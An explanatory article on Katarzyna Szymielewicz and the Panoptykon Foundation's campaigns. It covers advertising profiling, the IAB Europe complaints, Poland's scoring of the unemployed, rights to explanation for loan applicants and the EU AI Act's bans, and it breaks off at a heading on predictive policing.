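# Katarzyna Szymielewicz's digital-rights advocacy on the EU AI Act

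## Szymielewicz, Panoptykon and the case against profiling for advertising

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and activist who has campaigned since 2009 for limits on surveillance by states and companies. She co-founded the Panoptykon Foundation in Warsaw that year and is its president. She holds degrees in law from the University of Warsaw and in development studies from the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. From 2005 to 2009 she practised data protection and regulatory law at the international law firm Clifford Chance, according to her Privacy Conference 2018 speaker biography.

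The foundation is named after Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed to keep inmates always in the guards' sight. Its early work covered video surveillance, mandatory data retention and school lessons on privacy. Ashoka's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* (2015), an admiring profile from a network of social entrepreneurs that had elected her a fellow, counts 520 requests for public information and, over three years, 160 proposed amendments to laws. These figures measure activity more than results. From 2012 to 2020 Szymielewicz was also vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a coalition of privacy and civil rights groups that later campaigned jointly on the AI Act. She sat on a civic board advising Poland's minister of digital affairs from 2011 to 2016, and UODO, the Polish data protection authority, lists her as a member of the government's Council for Digital Affairs since January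 2024.

Four EU laws recur in her work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets the conditions for processing personal data and gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and makes the largest ones assess and reduce systemic risks. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition duties for dominant platforms. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. Negotiators usually settle the final text of such laws in closed-door talks called trilogues. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, first each adopt a position on the Commission's proposal. Small teams from all three bodies then negotiate a common text, and Parliament and the Council vote on it.

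### Three layers of a profile

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Szymielewicz told the Internet Health Report in 2019 that she was tired of hearing it defended on the grounds that people choose to publish their data. Her 2019 Quartz essay, *Your digital identity has three layers, and you can only protect one*, argues that people choose only a small part of what companies know about them.

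Suppose a woman has just had a baby. (In the essay, Szymielewicz mentions only a photograph of a newborn and the nappies; the other details here are based on the kinds of data she lists.) The woman posts a picture of the child, searches for colic remedies and likes a parents' page. She shares all of this knowingly, but her phone and apps also record her behaviour, including that she is online at four in the morning, how long she spends on an article about fevers, how fast she types, and that her phone is in the same house as one other phone every night. Software then compares all this with other users' data and guesses that she will need nappies, that she is worried about the child's health, and that she and her partner may be about to separate. These guesses are inferred data, which a system concludes about a person rather than data the person disclosed.

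Her control shrinks at each step. She can keep the photograph to herself. She can switch off location and block some tracking scripts, but using a phone at all leaves a record of times and places. She has almost no control over the inferences, because they depend on correlations in other people's data and on an algorithm she cannot inspect. If she withholds one fact, the software may reach the same conclusion from another.

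*Śledzenie i profilowanie w sieci* ("Tracking and profiling online"), a Panoptykon report by Szymielewicz and Iwańska (2019), shows how much login records reveal even without the content of messages. It includes data that one of the foundation's employees had obtained from an e-mail provider. Logins peaked at three in the afternoon and stopped between 26 August and 6 September, which was enough to infer a working day and a holiday. Szymielewicz and Iwańska note that e-mail is a fairly unintrusive service compared with a search engine.

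It is much less clear how accurate the inferences are. In the essay, Szymielewicz calls the online profile a "caricature" and warns that banks, employers and officials trust it over the person's own word. When the Internet Health Report asked whether profiles are inaccurate, she answered "Who knows?", since nobody outside the companies sees them whole. That answer is safer than the essay's claim, and her case doesn't depend on profiles being inaccurate, because a correct guess about an illness intrudes more than a wrong one. The essay also moves too quickly from advertising to loans, jobs and visas, without a documented case in which an advertising profile decided any of them. Its comparison with a Chinese score for every citizen was wrong as stated, since China had no single national score.

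At this stage her remedy was conciliatory. She wanted companies to open their profiles, ask people questions instead of guessing, and respect the answers, and she expected the GDPR's right of access to help persuade them. But she also gave a reason to doubt that they would agree. About a year after the GDPR took effect, she told Chojnowski, an interviewer, "Big companies do not care about what I declare." If advertisers pay for observed behaviour, a company that replaced its guesses with people's answers would give up most of its product.

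### Should people sell their data?

One response to this imbalance is to make personal data the property of the people it describes and let them charge for it. Marcin Petrykowski, chief executive of the technology firm Atende, made the business case to Szymielewicz in a panel recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Do we know how much our data is worth?* (2021). He argued that platforms get their raw material free, while manufacturers have to pay for theirs, and that small automatic payments could now correct this. He said such payments would keep services open to everyone, including people who cannot afford subscriptions.

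Brittany Kaiser, co-founder of the Own Your Data Foundation, made the moral case at a panel summarised in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ownership or rights* (2020). She compares data to a rental property: the owner agrees terms in advance, collects rent and can claim damages if the tenant breaks the agreement. She argues that even $17 a quarter, her figure for what Facebook earns from each user's data, would matter to someone living on less than $2 a day. Other proposals are more modest. In *Ownership of User-Held Data*, Jurcys, Donewald and colleagues claim ownership only for data that people collect and keep in their own personal clouds. *Data Unions*, an article in the California Law Review, proposes that users organise collectively so that none of them has to deal with a platform alone.

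Szymielewicz told the 2021 panel that payouts would "put a seal on our digital slavery". She argued that once people accept money, "large or small", they lose their standing to object to abuse, and that they have no technical or legal means of negotiating how a company uses what it has bought. Observed behaviour is the valuable part, so companies would in effect be paying for permission to keep watching people.

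In *Privacy as Property?*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove strengthens the argument. He points out that rights to delete data or withdraw consent are currently inalienable, and that a company buying data might demand that the seller give them up. This is a good objection to selling data but a weaker one to payment as such, because a European who took money for data today would still keep her GDPR rights. Szymielewicz's claim that any payout ends the "rights-based framework" therefore goes too far. She allowed for payouts herself later in the same session, saying that if platforms had to open up to alternative services, one user might choose a subscription, another a payout and a third a publicly funded service modelled on the BBC.

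The evidence on money weakens both the case for paying people for their data and the case for subscriptions. Avinash Collis, an economist on the panel, paid Americans for their Facebook data in a study. Women, Black participants and people on low incomes accepted less, so a market in data would probably pay least to those who already earn least. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's account, average revenue per user in Uganda is about $7, which makes Kaiser's sum look optimistic for the people she has in mind. Szymielewicz prefers subscriptions, but Collis also found that under 1% of Americans would pay even a small sum, such as a dollar, for a social network or search engine without advertising. She relied on signs that more people are willing to pay. The Polish Economic Institute's survey of 944 people, presented at the same session, put the price of a fully private Google at $3.46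 a month, above the $2.54 that Google earned per Polish user. However, respondents did not have to pay that amount, and 69% said that internet services should be free.

### How an advertising auction works

Most people never see the market in which these profiles circulate. Szymielewicz and Iwańska reconstructed it from industry documents and interviews with advertising firms. In real-time bidding, advertisers compete for a single showing of an advertisement to a single person while a page loads:

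1. A browser connects to a website. The site looks up the visitor's identifier, or assigns one, and alerts its advertising server.
2. The server passes the free space and what it knows of the visitor to a supply-side platform, software that sells on the publisher's behalf.
3. An advertising exchange sends out a *bid request*. It contains the identifier, the address of the page and a category for its content and, where the seller has them, the visitor's year of birth, sex, location, IP address and interests.
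4. Demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers, check the identifier against their own records, pull in more data from outside suppliers and compare the result with a "look-alike", a statistical portrait of a likely customer.
5. The highest bidder shows its advertisement and may store the visitor's data.

The whole process takes about 200 milliseconds, and showing an ad once sells for $0.0005 on average. Szymielewicz and Iwańska are less concerned with the price than with the number of firms that receive the request, which may be in the hundreds. Losing bidders receive the same data as the winner. Large exchanges forbid them to keep it, but only by contract, and Szymielewicz and Iwańska could not establish whether anyone enforces the rule. A firm that wants to build up a profile lawfully needs to win only one auction.

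### The complaint against Google and IAB Europe

On 28 January 2019 Panoptykon filed a complaint with the Polish data protection authority against Google and IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising. Google runs one of the two dominant ad auction systems, and IAB's technical arm publishes the standard for the other, OpenRTB. The complaint built on earlier ones filed in Britain and Ireland in September 2018 by Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, the academic Michael Veale and Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave.

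As Szymielewicz (2019) explained in *Legal battle over online behavioural advertising widening*, the complainants held that bid requests broadcast more data than advertising needs and that nobody controls the data afterwards. The data could include categories as sensitive as "Incest/Abuse Support", which was on IAB's list. The complainants saw both problems as faults in the system's design, so whoever sets the standard should answer as a *controller*, the GDPR's term for a party that determines why and how to process personal data.

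IAB replied that it only writes a technical protocol that companies choose whether to adopt, and that its categories describe pages, not people. Szymielewicz answered that a library may label a section "substance abuse" but may not put that label on a reader who walks in. On the protocol, she quoted IAB's own specification, which "strongly recommended" personal identifiers and warned that leaving out recommended data could "dramatically diminish" a request's value. Panoptykon had also spent much of 2018 asking advertising firms what data they held on individuals. Most refused to answer, saying they couldn't identify the person asking, although they could evidently single out the same person for an advertisement.

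The legal theory also drew criticism from outside the industry. A commentary in Business Law Today objected that treating IAB as controller for everything done through OpenRTB would "dramatically (and improperly)" expand the definition of a controller. The courts have so far taken a position between the two.

The Belgian data protection authority took up a group of complaints, including Panoptykon's, but concentrated on IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework, the system behind many consent pop-ups. The framework stores a visitor's choices in a string of characters, the TC String, and distributes it to advertising companies. In February 2022 the authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and demanded a compliance plan. On appeal, the Brussels Market Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024 (case C-604/22). According to *EU digital advertising*, a summary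 by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court held that the string is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe is a joint controller for recording people's preferences, though not automatically for what other firms do with them later.

The Market Court gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025. IAB Europe stressed that the court had annulled the Belgian decision. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, insist in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court struck out only three points, two of them procedural defects that it repaired itself. The regulator's notice, *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), partly supports both accounts. It reports that the court annulled the decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine.

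The court also refused to treat IAB Europe as controller for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, the point that matters most for Panoptykon's original argument. The complainants had limited the Belgian case to the consent system. The authority had widened it on its own initiative, but the court found nothing in the file to support the wider finding. The complainants therefore won on the consent pop-ups, but their claim that the author of an auction standard is responsible for the data broadcast through it remained unproven.

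These rulings do not settle anything about Google either. Ireland's regulator, which is the lead regulator for Google across the EU, opened an inquiry into Google's advertising exchange in 2019, as AdExchanger's *Irish Regulators Begin Investigating Google For GDPR Infringement* reported. In Poland, a separate complaint against the news site Interia.pl partly succeeded in January 2022. The Polish authority agreed that publishers should give people access to their advertising profiles, but people still had no practical way to get them, according to a notice attached to Panoptykon Foundation's *Panoptykon files complaints against Google and IAB Europe* (2019).

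### One woman's Facebook feed

Since companies would not disclose the profiles they held on users, Panoptykon tried to infer them from the advertisements users saw. Piotr Sapiezynski, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, helped it examine the Facebook feed of "Joanna", a toddler's mother who had lost a parent to cancer and complained that Facebook kept showing her content about illness. Anna Obem and Karolina Iwańska of Panoptykon describe the results in *Algorithms of trauma* (2021), published by EDRi.

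Over two months the team analysed more than 2,000 advertisements. About one in five concerned health, and many of those featured terminally ill children or fertility problems. Facebook had assigned Joanna 21 health-related interests, including "oncology", "genetic disorder" and "spinal muscular atrophy". When she used the platform's controls to disable these interests, advertisements aimed at them disappeared, but Facebook inferred new interests, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". When she asked for fewer advertisements about parenting, their number fell and then rose again. After two months the number of disturbing advertisements had returned almost to its starting level.

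Panoptykon's explanation is that two separate processes decide which advertisements a user sees. Advertisers choose an audience, partly by interest, and Facebook's delivery system then chooses who in that audience sees the advertisement. The settings restrict the advertisers' choice but not Facebook's own predictions. The pattern is consistent with this, but an outside team could not observe the delivery system, and Facebook had not meaningfully answered Joanna's request for the data behind particular advertisements.

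Joanna's case shows that Facebook's controls do not reliably let users escape a subject, but it cannot show how common the failure is. She came to the study because she had noticed a problem, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell whether one health advertisement in five is unusual for a mother of her age. The study also did not measure her anxiety, so the evidence of harm is her own account. There is some evidence of advertisers' targeting beyond her case. The Markup's *How Big Pharma Finds Sick Users on Facebook* (2021) found that the maker of a drug for a rare inherited disease targeted users interested in "genetic disorder", one of Joanna's tags. The same investigation found advertisements for a cancer drug aimed at people interested in bourbon and Corona beer, which shows how loose these inferences can be.

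### The proposed ban and what the DSA prohibits

By the end of 2021 Szymielewicz had moved from asking companies to listen to opposing their business model. She told the Internet Governance Forum panel that her job was to prove the dominant platforms' model harmful, "and therefore we should not allow it". That autumn, Panoptykon publicly called for the DSA to restrict the use of algorithmic predictions in advertising and recommendations. In January 2022, before a vote in the European Parliament, the foundation published a joint appeal from civil society groups and European entrepreneurs to end surveillance-based advertising, which tracks people across services and targets them by profile.

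Industry opponents answered that this would hurt small firms and publishers. A shop that sells pram covers cannot afford a television campaign, but it can afford to reach a few hundred new parents. A news site with no information about its readers has less to offer an advertiser. Szymielewicz and Iwańska themselves write that advertisers increasingly pay for sales instead of views, so publishers need data to command a good price. They answer that media can earn money from advertising without tracking people, for instance by matching advertisements to the content of the page, and that Google and Facebook hold the strongest position in the tracking market anyway. Small businesses were divided on the issue, since some entrepreneurs signed the 2022 appeal, but the signatures do not show how many firms agreed with them.

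The Polish Economic Institute's survey of users' preferences doesn't settle the debate over profiling for advertising, because it didn't offer the option of advertisements matched to the page, such as one for tyres beside an article about cars. Respondents would have wanted compensation for receiving random advertisements in place of targeted ones, and Collis expected platforms to make up lost revenue by showing more advertisements.

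The DSA, adopted in 2022, contains two narrower bans. Article 26 bars online platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses special categories of data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 28 bars them from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Szymielewicz said in the European AI Fund's 2023 *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon* that targeting by sensitive characteristics should now stop.

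Other profiling for advertising remained lawful if it met the GDPR's conditions. Article 26 also applies only to online platforms, so it generally does not cover an auction for ad space on a newspaper's own page. In a feed like Joanna's, the ban would cover the tag "oncology" if it counts as health data, but not "parenting". If a delivery system learns from clicks alone that a user lingers over pictures of sick children, a regulator may find no labelled category.

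## Opaque decisions in Poland and the right to an explanation

Joanna could not find out why Facebook kept showing her advertisements about illness, because the company did not disclose how it chose them. In January 2020 Szymielewicz wrote about similar secrecy in public services in "Black-Boxed Politics", an essay with the computer scientist Agata Foryciarz and the philosopher Daniel Leufer. A "black box" is a system whose workings people cannot see or follow. Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) argue that the label often excuses officials and companies from explaining decisions they could explain quite easily.

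### The argument of "Black-Boxed Politics"

The essay begins by separating technical opacity from secrecy. A neural network may combine so many numbers that nobody can retrace how it reached a result. Other systems are opaque only because their owners keep them confidential. The authors' example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to build a lie detector for border checks. When Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for its ethics assessment, the authorities refused on the ground that the document was commercial information. No technical obstacle prevented them from releasing it. (The EU's General Court granted Breyer partial access in December 2021.)

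The authors point out that many of the systems that caused scandals over bias used regression or decision trees, not neural networks. Statisticians have used these methods for decades, and a specialist can read them line by line. If journalists describe all of these systems as inscrutable AI, the designers of the simple ones escape questions they could answer.

The essay's central premise is that people make the most important decisions before a model produces anything. They choose what it should predict, which data it learns from, which errors they will tolerate and when it is good enough to use. The essay illustrates this with a fictional data scientist, Jasmine, whose hospital has 50 places in a health programme and more than 1,200 patients. The hospital already has software that predicts what each patient will cost next year, and it could easily give the places to the patients with the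 highest predicted costs.

A real system used in American hospitals did almost exactly this. Suppose two patients are equally ill with diabetes, but the hospital spent $9,000 on one last year and $6,000 on the other. A model that predicts cost perfectly will still put the first patient ahead. American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the real system favoured healthier white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in *Science* in 2019 and calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The mistake was using cost to measure need, and anyone told about that choice could have questioned it without seeing the model.

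Jasmine therefore asks the doctors to define a "needy" patient, and to decide whether it is worse to miss a sick person or to give a place to a healthy one. Foryciarz and colleagues want institutions to publish answers like these, along with the type of model, its training data and test results. They ask this of systems that make decisions about people, above all in the public sector, and do not call for public scrutiny of every design decision in every system.

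### Accuracy, trade secrets and gaming

The essay cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who found that simpler models are often as accurate as opaque ones, contrary to what defenders of opaque models claim. Her point holds best for tables of facts such as age, income and past illness, which most scoring systems use. It doesn't apply to recognising images or translating text, where neural networks were already far ahead in 2020, as the essay acknowledges. In any case, the hospital's choice of cost over need had nothing to do with the complexity of the model.

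On trade secrets, the authors follow a Council of Europe recommendation that public bodies should not buy systems from suppliers who refuse to waive confidentiality for a human rights assessment. This works for a ministry, which can choose another supplier, but it gives no leverage over a private bank. A session summary that Szymielewicz wrote for Panoptykon Foundation (2021) makes the more practical point that courts and regulators already handle confidential material, so they can inspect a system without publishing it.

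The objection about gaming is harder to dismiss, because if people know which answers earn help, some will give those answers even when they are false. Foryciarz and colleagues reply in passing that a system open to gaming is often badly designed and arbitrary. That is fair when a system relies on statements nobody can check, but even a well-designed fraud check may lose some value once people know what triggers it.

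An explanation may also be of little use to the person who receives it. The speakers at Szymielewicz's session agreed that people affected by a decision usually care less about the model than about which data it used, who can see that data and how to challenge the result. They also said that people who object to being judged by a statistical generalisation tend to keep objecting however well someone explains it.

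### What has dated since 2020

The essay describes current AI as "nothing more than advanced statistical models" and treats no other kind as a realistic prospect. This is still defensible as an account of how developers build models, since training fits numerical parameters to data, but it is out of date as a guide to what models can do. They now work as agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, choosing many of the intermediate steps themselves.

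Technical opacity has therefore become a larger part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* describes a current model as an "impenetrable cluster of numerical values", but maintains that people still know a good deal about how such systems work. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, however, holds that nobody can meaningfully translate the reasoning of deep learning and multi-agent systems into human terms.

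The argument about human choices is strongest where an institution decides how to use a model's output. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the law professor Cofone describes a tool that predicted how long elderly American patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. That target was a management decision, regardless of how complex the model was.

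The claim that a system's goals can be worked out from its designers' technical choices is less convincing now. A benefits office that uses an agent built on a general-purpose model did not choose the training data, and the model's developer may never have considered benefits decisions. A claimant would need a record of what the agent did in her case, which data it consulted and which steps an official approved, because she would learn little from a list of design choices.

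### How Poland scored the unemployed

The essay's approach fits a Polish system that used no machine learning. From 2014 to 2019, every job centre in Poland scored unemployed people with a questionnaire and assigned each one of three "profiles of assistance". The Constitutional Tribunal describes the procedure in its judgment on the scheme, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018).

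The questionnaire had 24 questions. The computer filled in eight answers from the registration file, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. A clerk asked the other 16 questions in an interview. The unemployed person answered freely, but the clerk had to fit each answer to a fixed list, usually by ticking a single option. If someone had registered both to find work and to get health insurance, the clerk had to record one of these as the main reason.

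The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning worse prospects. Twelve questions measured "distance from the labour market", eleven measured "readiness" to return to it, and one, about obstacles to taking a job, counted towards both. The software added up the points, multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed thresholds. The highest-scoring answers included low education, long unemployment and not looking for work independently.

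| Profile | Whom it was meant for | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work soon | Job placement; training, vouchers or start-up money only "in justified cases" | 2% |
| II | People with middling prospects | Nearly all services, including training and subsidised work | 65% |
| III | People furthest from work | Group counselling, workshops, supported employment and social co-operatives; careers advice only "in justified cases" | 33% |

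The shares come from Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*. Profile III officially offered the most intensive support, but its special programmes were hardly available. Flaszyńska, in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, calls the instruments for people far from the labour market symbolic. So the third of unemployed people with the worst prospects were shut out of most ordinary help and got little in its place.

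The law said that a profile should match a person's needs, but internal documents show that the ministry calibrated the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15–70–15. Job centres had too little money for everyone who qualified. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in an active programme, while about 90% belonged to a priority group. The formula made the effects of this shortage look like the results of individual assessments. It also missed the intended split, putting hardly anyone in profile I.

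Some of the fixed answers also conflicted with the law. One question asked what the person could do to improve her chances, and the possible answers included working without a contract, which Polish labour law forbids. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude.

A clerk could override the result but had to record detailed reasons. Nationally, clerks changed fewer than 4% of profiles. Panoptykon's 2015 figures from 35 offices, which the Tribunal cites, show that the chance of a change depended heavily on where a person lived. Some offices made changes fairly often and on their own initiative, while others did so almost never or only on a written request. The low national figure also understates the clerks' influence, because some adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted.

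### Panoptykon's fight for the scoring rules

In January 2014, before the scheme started, Panoptykon sent the labour ministry its objections to the draft regulation (*Stanowisko Fundacji Panoptykon dotyczące projektu rozporządzenia o profilowaniu pomocy dla bezrobotnego*, 2014). The ministry kept the questionnaire and scoring secret, arguing that the unemployed would otherwise learn the right answers. Panoptykon went to court, and in April 2016 the administrative court in Warsaw confirmed that the formula was public information. Niklas reports that the foundation's intervention had already made the questions public and that the scoring rules came out after the judgment.

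Secrecy had not stopped unemployed people from trying to influence their profiles, and they could easily guess that "I'm not prepared to do anything" was a bad answer. But it did prevent informed criticism, and it misled even researchers. In a 2020 article, Kuziemski and Misuraca mistook this simple points table for an AI system.

In October 2015 Szymielewicz, Jędrzej Niklas and the sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska published a Panoptykon report on the scheme, based on interviews and on statistics from 100 offices. According to a Panoptykon Foundation summary (2016), they called for criteria set in generally binding law, the removal of terms based on stereotypes, and a right of appeal.

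The Ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich) took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights*, GISWatch's 2019 country report on Poland, credits Panoptykon's activists with persuading him. They probably helped, but his office had been writing to the minister about profiling since December 2014, and the data protection authority also had doubts.

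On 6 June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16* (2018) gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. The judges unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, because only a statute may determine which personal data the state collects. But they held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. The ruling did not declare scoring unlawful, and parliament could have kept the system by writing the rules into a statute.

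In a companion decision, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018), the Tribunal listed further defects for parliament to fix. People who refused profiling lost their registration as unemployed. The law did not specify how long offices could keep the answers, clearly allow people to ask for a new profile, or settle whether a clerk could correct the computer's result. The judges noted that others, "especially" Panoptykon, had already identified many of these faults.

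Parliament abolished profiling from 14 June 2019 instead of repairing it. In a ministry survey of all job centres, almost 45% of respondents said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, while almost 35% found it useful. According to Flaszyńska, staff complained that the closed list of help attached to each profile kept them from acting effectively. The court cases made the rules public and set a deadline, but the tool's poor record in job centres must have made it easier to abandon.

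### Explaining a refused loan

Panoptykon obtained a more lasting right in banking. Under the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" mainly when a decision is based solely on automated processing. A bank can argue that this right does not apply if an employee approves the computer's result. While Poland was adapting its laws to the GDPR, Panoptykon pressed for a right to an explanation regardless of how the bank reached its decision.

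Since May 2019, Article 70a of the Banking Law has given every loan applicant the right to an explanation. Previously it covered only businesses. On request, a bank must explain in writing how it assessed the applicant's creditworthiness and state which factors, including which personal data, influenced the assessment. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. If the decision is automated, Article 105a also lets the applicant state her case and have a human decide again.

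The statute does not require the bank to disclose how much each factor counted. A letter that lists income, existing debts and repayment history may therefore satisfy the wording and still leave a rejected applicant unsure why she was refused. It would help her more to know that she would have got the loan if her monthly repayments had been 400 złoty lower.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have since strengthened the applicant's position under the GDPR. In SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Polish job-centre score would probably have counted as a decision under that test, since clerks accepted it more than 96% of the time.

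The other case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), began when a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking the explanation. Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz had proposed a similar approach five years earlier, in which people would get an explanation that a layperson can use but the model would not have to be published.

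EU law is also moving towards the Polish approach of covering partly automated decisions. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to an explanation and human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

### Other state algorithms and the national AI policy

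Panoptykon examined the wider digitalisation of Polish social policy in GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016). The 2019 GISWatch report describes three more systems that went wrong in different ways. Since 2013 a program called e-WUŚ has checked patients' health insurance before each appointment, and faulty data led it to reject thousands of insured people. They can still see a doctor if they sign a statement and prove their insurance within two weeks. This works for most patients, but less well for homeless people without documents and migrants without a national identity number.

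A central database of welfare recipients helps officials detect fraud by comparing claims with records held elsewhere. The government expanded it without public debate and treated data-sharing agreements as a technical matter. The report found no information on how many errors the database made.

The state fund for disabled people, by contrast, distributes money between local governments by a formula set out in law. Because the formula was public, disability organisations could object that it relied on poor data from the 2011 census and propose changes to the mathematics. In 2018 they won more money for some kinds of support, although the census problem remained. The unemployed had no comparable information to argue with until Panoptykon went to court.

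According to GISWatch, the digital ministry's 2018 groundwork for a national AI strategy mentioned privacy and discrimination but mostly stressed efficiency, innovation and growth. *AlgoPolska*, a report from two Polish think tanks (Mileszyk, Paszcza and Tarkowski, 2019), proposed shifting the debate from AI to automated decisions, because simple rules can affect people just as much. It also proposed that the law name areas in which only humans may decide. Szymielewicz took part in a seminar on the report, but that doesn't mean she endorsed its proposals.

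The government adopted its first AI policy in December 2020, and in 2025 the digital ministry published a draft successor covering the period to 2030. By then Szymielewicz sat on the Council for Digital Affairs, which advises the minister.

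## The EU AI Act: bans, the rights of affected people and the Polish law

Polish bank customers had a right to an explanation by 2019, but the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 contained no similar right. The Commission had modelled its draft on EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that law, a manufacturer tests its product, documents the result and attaches a CE mark, and inspectors monitor the market. The draft put most duties on *providers*, who develop an AI system, and a few on *users* (later renamed *deployers*), the organisations that use it.

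An affected person, someone a system helps to make a decision about, is usually neither. The Commission expected her to rely on existing law, such as the GDPR and anti-discrimination rules, and to use the provider's documentation as evidence. She can only do that if she finds out that a system was involved, and for most high-risk systems the draft didn't require anyone to tell her.

### The coalition's demands

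Panoptykon worked on these gaps mainly through the coalition around EDRi. EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon and seven other groups drafted *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which 114 organisations supported that November. The groups wanted individuals to have the right not to be subject to a prohibited or non-compliant system and the right to an intelligible explanation of any decision made with AI assistance. They also wanted public interest groups to be able to file complaints that would trigger an investigation. They pointed out that the Commission could extend the list of high-risk uses but not the list of bans, and that the Commission expected only 1 to 25 supervisory posts per country.

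The Council's position of December 2022 added a blanket exemption for national security and exceptions for police and migration authorities. Parliament's position of June 2023, by contrast, adopted many of the bans the coalition had proposed. As the trilogue began, thirteen groups, again including Panoptykon, drafted *EU Trilogues*, a list of demands with about 150 signatories. Much of it defended Parliament's text against the Council's. These joint documents show what Panoptykon helped to write and was willing to sign, but not which ideas came from Szymielewicz.

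The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025.

### Manipulation, and a feed that feeds on anxiety

The 2021 draft banned subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The coalition wanted to drop the harm condition, arguing that distorting someone's behaviour already injures their autonomy. It also wanted to protect people made vulnerable by any sensitive characteristic, including health.

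The final Article 5 extends the draft's ban to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques and covers a system's effects as well as its maker's aims. It is narrower than the draft in requiring that the technique appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and that the harm be "significant". A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

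Even if a regulator could prove that Facebook's ranking system had learned that frightening posts keep Joanna, the mother whose feed kept returning to illness, watching videos, that would not be enough under the first ban. The regulator would also have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive, that it led her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and that significant harm followed or was likely. The act's recitals make this slightly easier, since they cover harm that builds up over time and don't require an intention to cause it. But it is doubtful that watching one more video counts as a "decision", and the company would answer that its software predicts clicks and isn't meant to manipulate anyone. The second ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but grief and fear of illness are not on its list of vulnerabilities unless they amount to a disability.

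Her feed would therefore probably fall outside both bans. The coalition's wording would have given her a much better case. But it would also have covered a good deal of ordinary commerce, such as a pharmacy that advertises cough syrup to people with colds, so lawmakers had some reason to want a harm test, though the word "significant" sets a high threshold for it.

### Biometric surveillance and national security

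The coalition wanted a ban on facial recognition in public places with no exceptions, covering both live identification and later searches of recorded footage, by the police, companies or anyone else. Article 5 bans only live identification for law enforcement, and permits it for three purposes. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in a list of crimes, from murder to environmental crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The member state must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

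The ban doesn't apply if the police film a demonstration on Saturday and search the faces on Monday. The act treats such a search as high-risk, so it needs a link to a crime and, in most cases, the police must request approval within 48 hours.

Governments defended the exceptions with urgent cases such as child abductions, in which software can search thousands of camera feeds that officers could not watch themselves. The coalition answered that such systems contribute to mass surveillance and harm already marginalised people most. Another objection is that finding one child requires scanning every face that passes the cameras, so a city must install the network before the emergency and will still have it afterwards. The emergency argument is strong for the first two purposes but weak for the third, under which police may look for someone who committed a robbery years ago.

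The act exempts systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from all its rules, including the bans. Governments justified this by citing the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The coalition had asked negotiators to reject the exemption, and some case law supported its position. In 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties on telecoms companies, so it doesn't settle what the EU may demand of an intelligence service running its own software.

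### Predictive policing and emotion recognition

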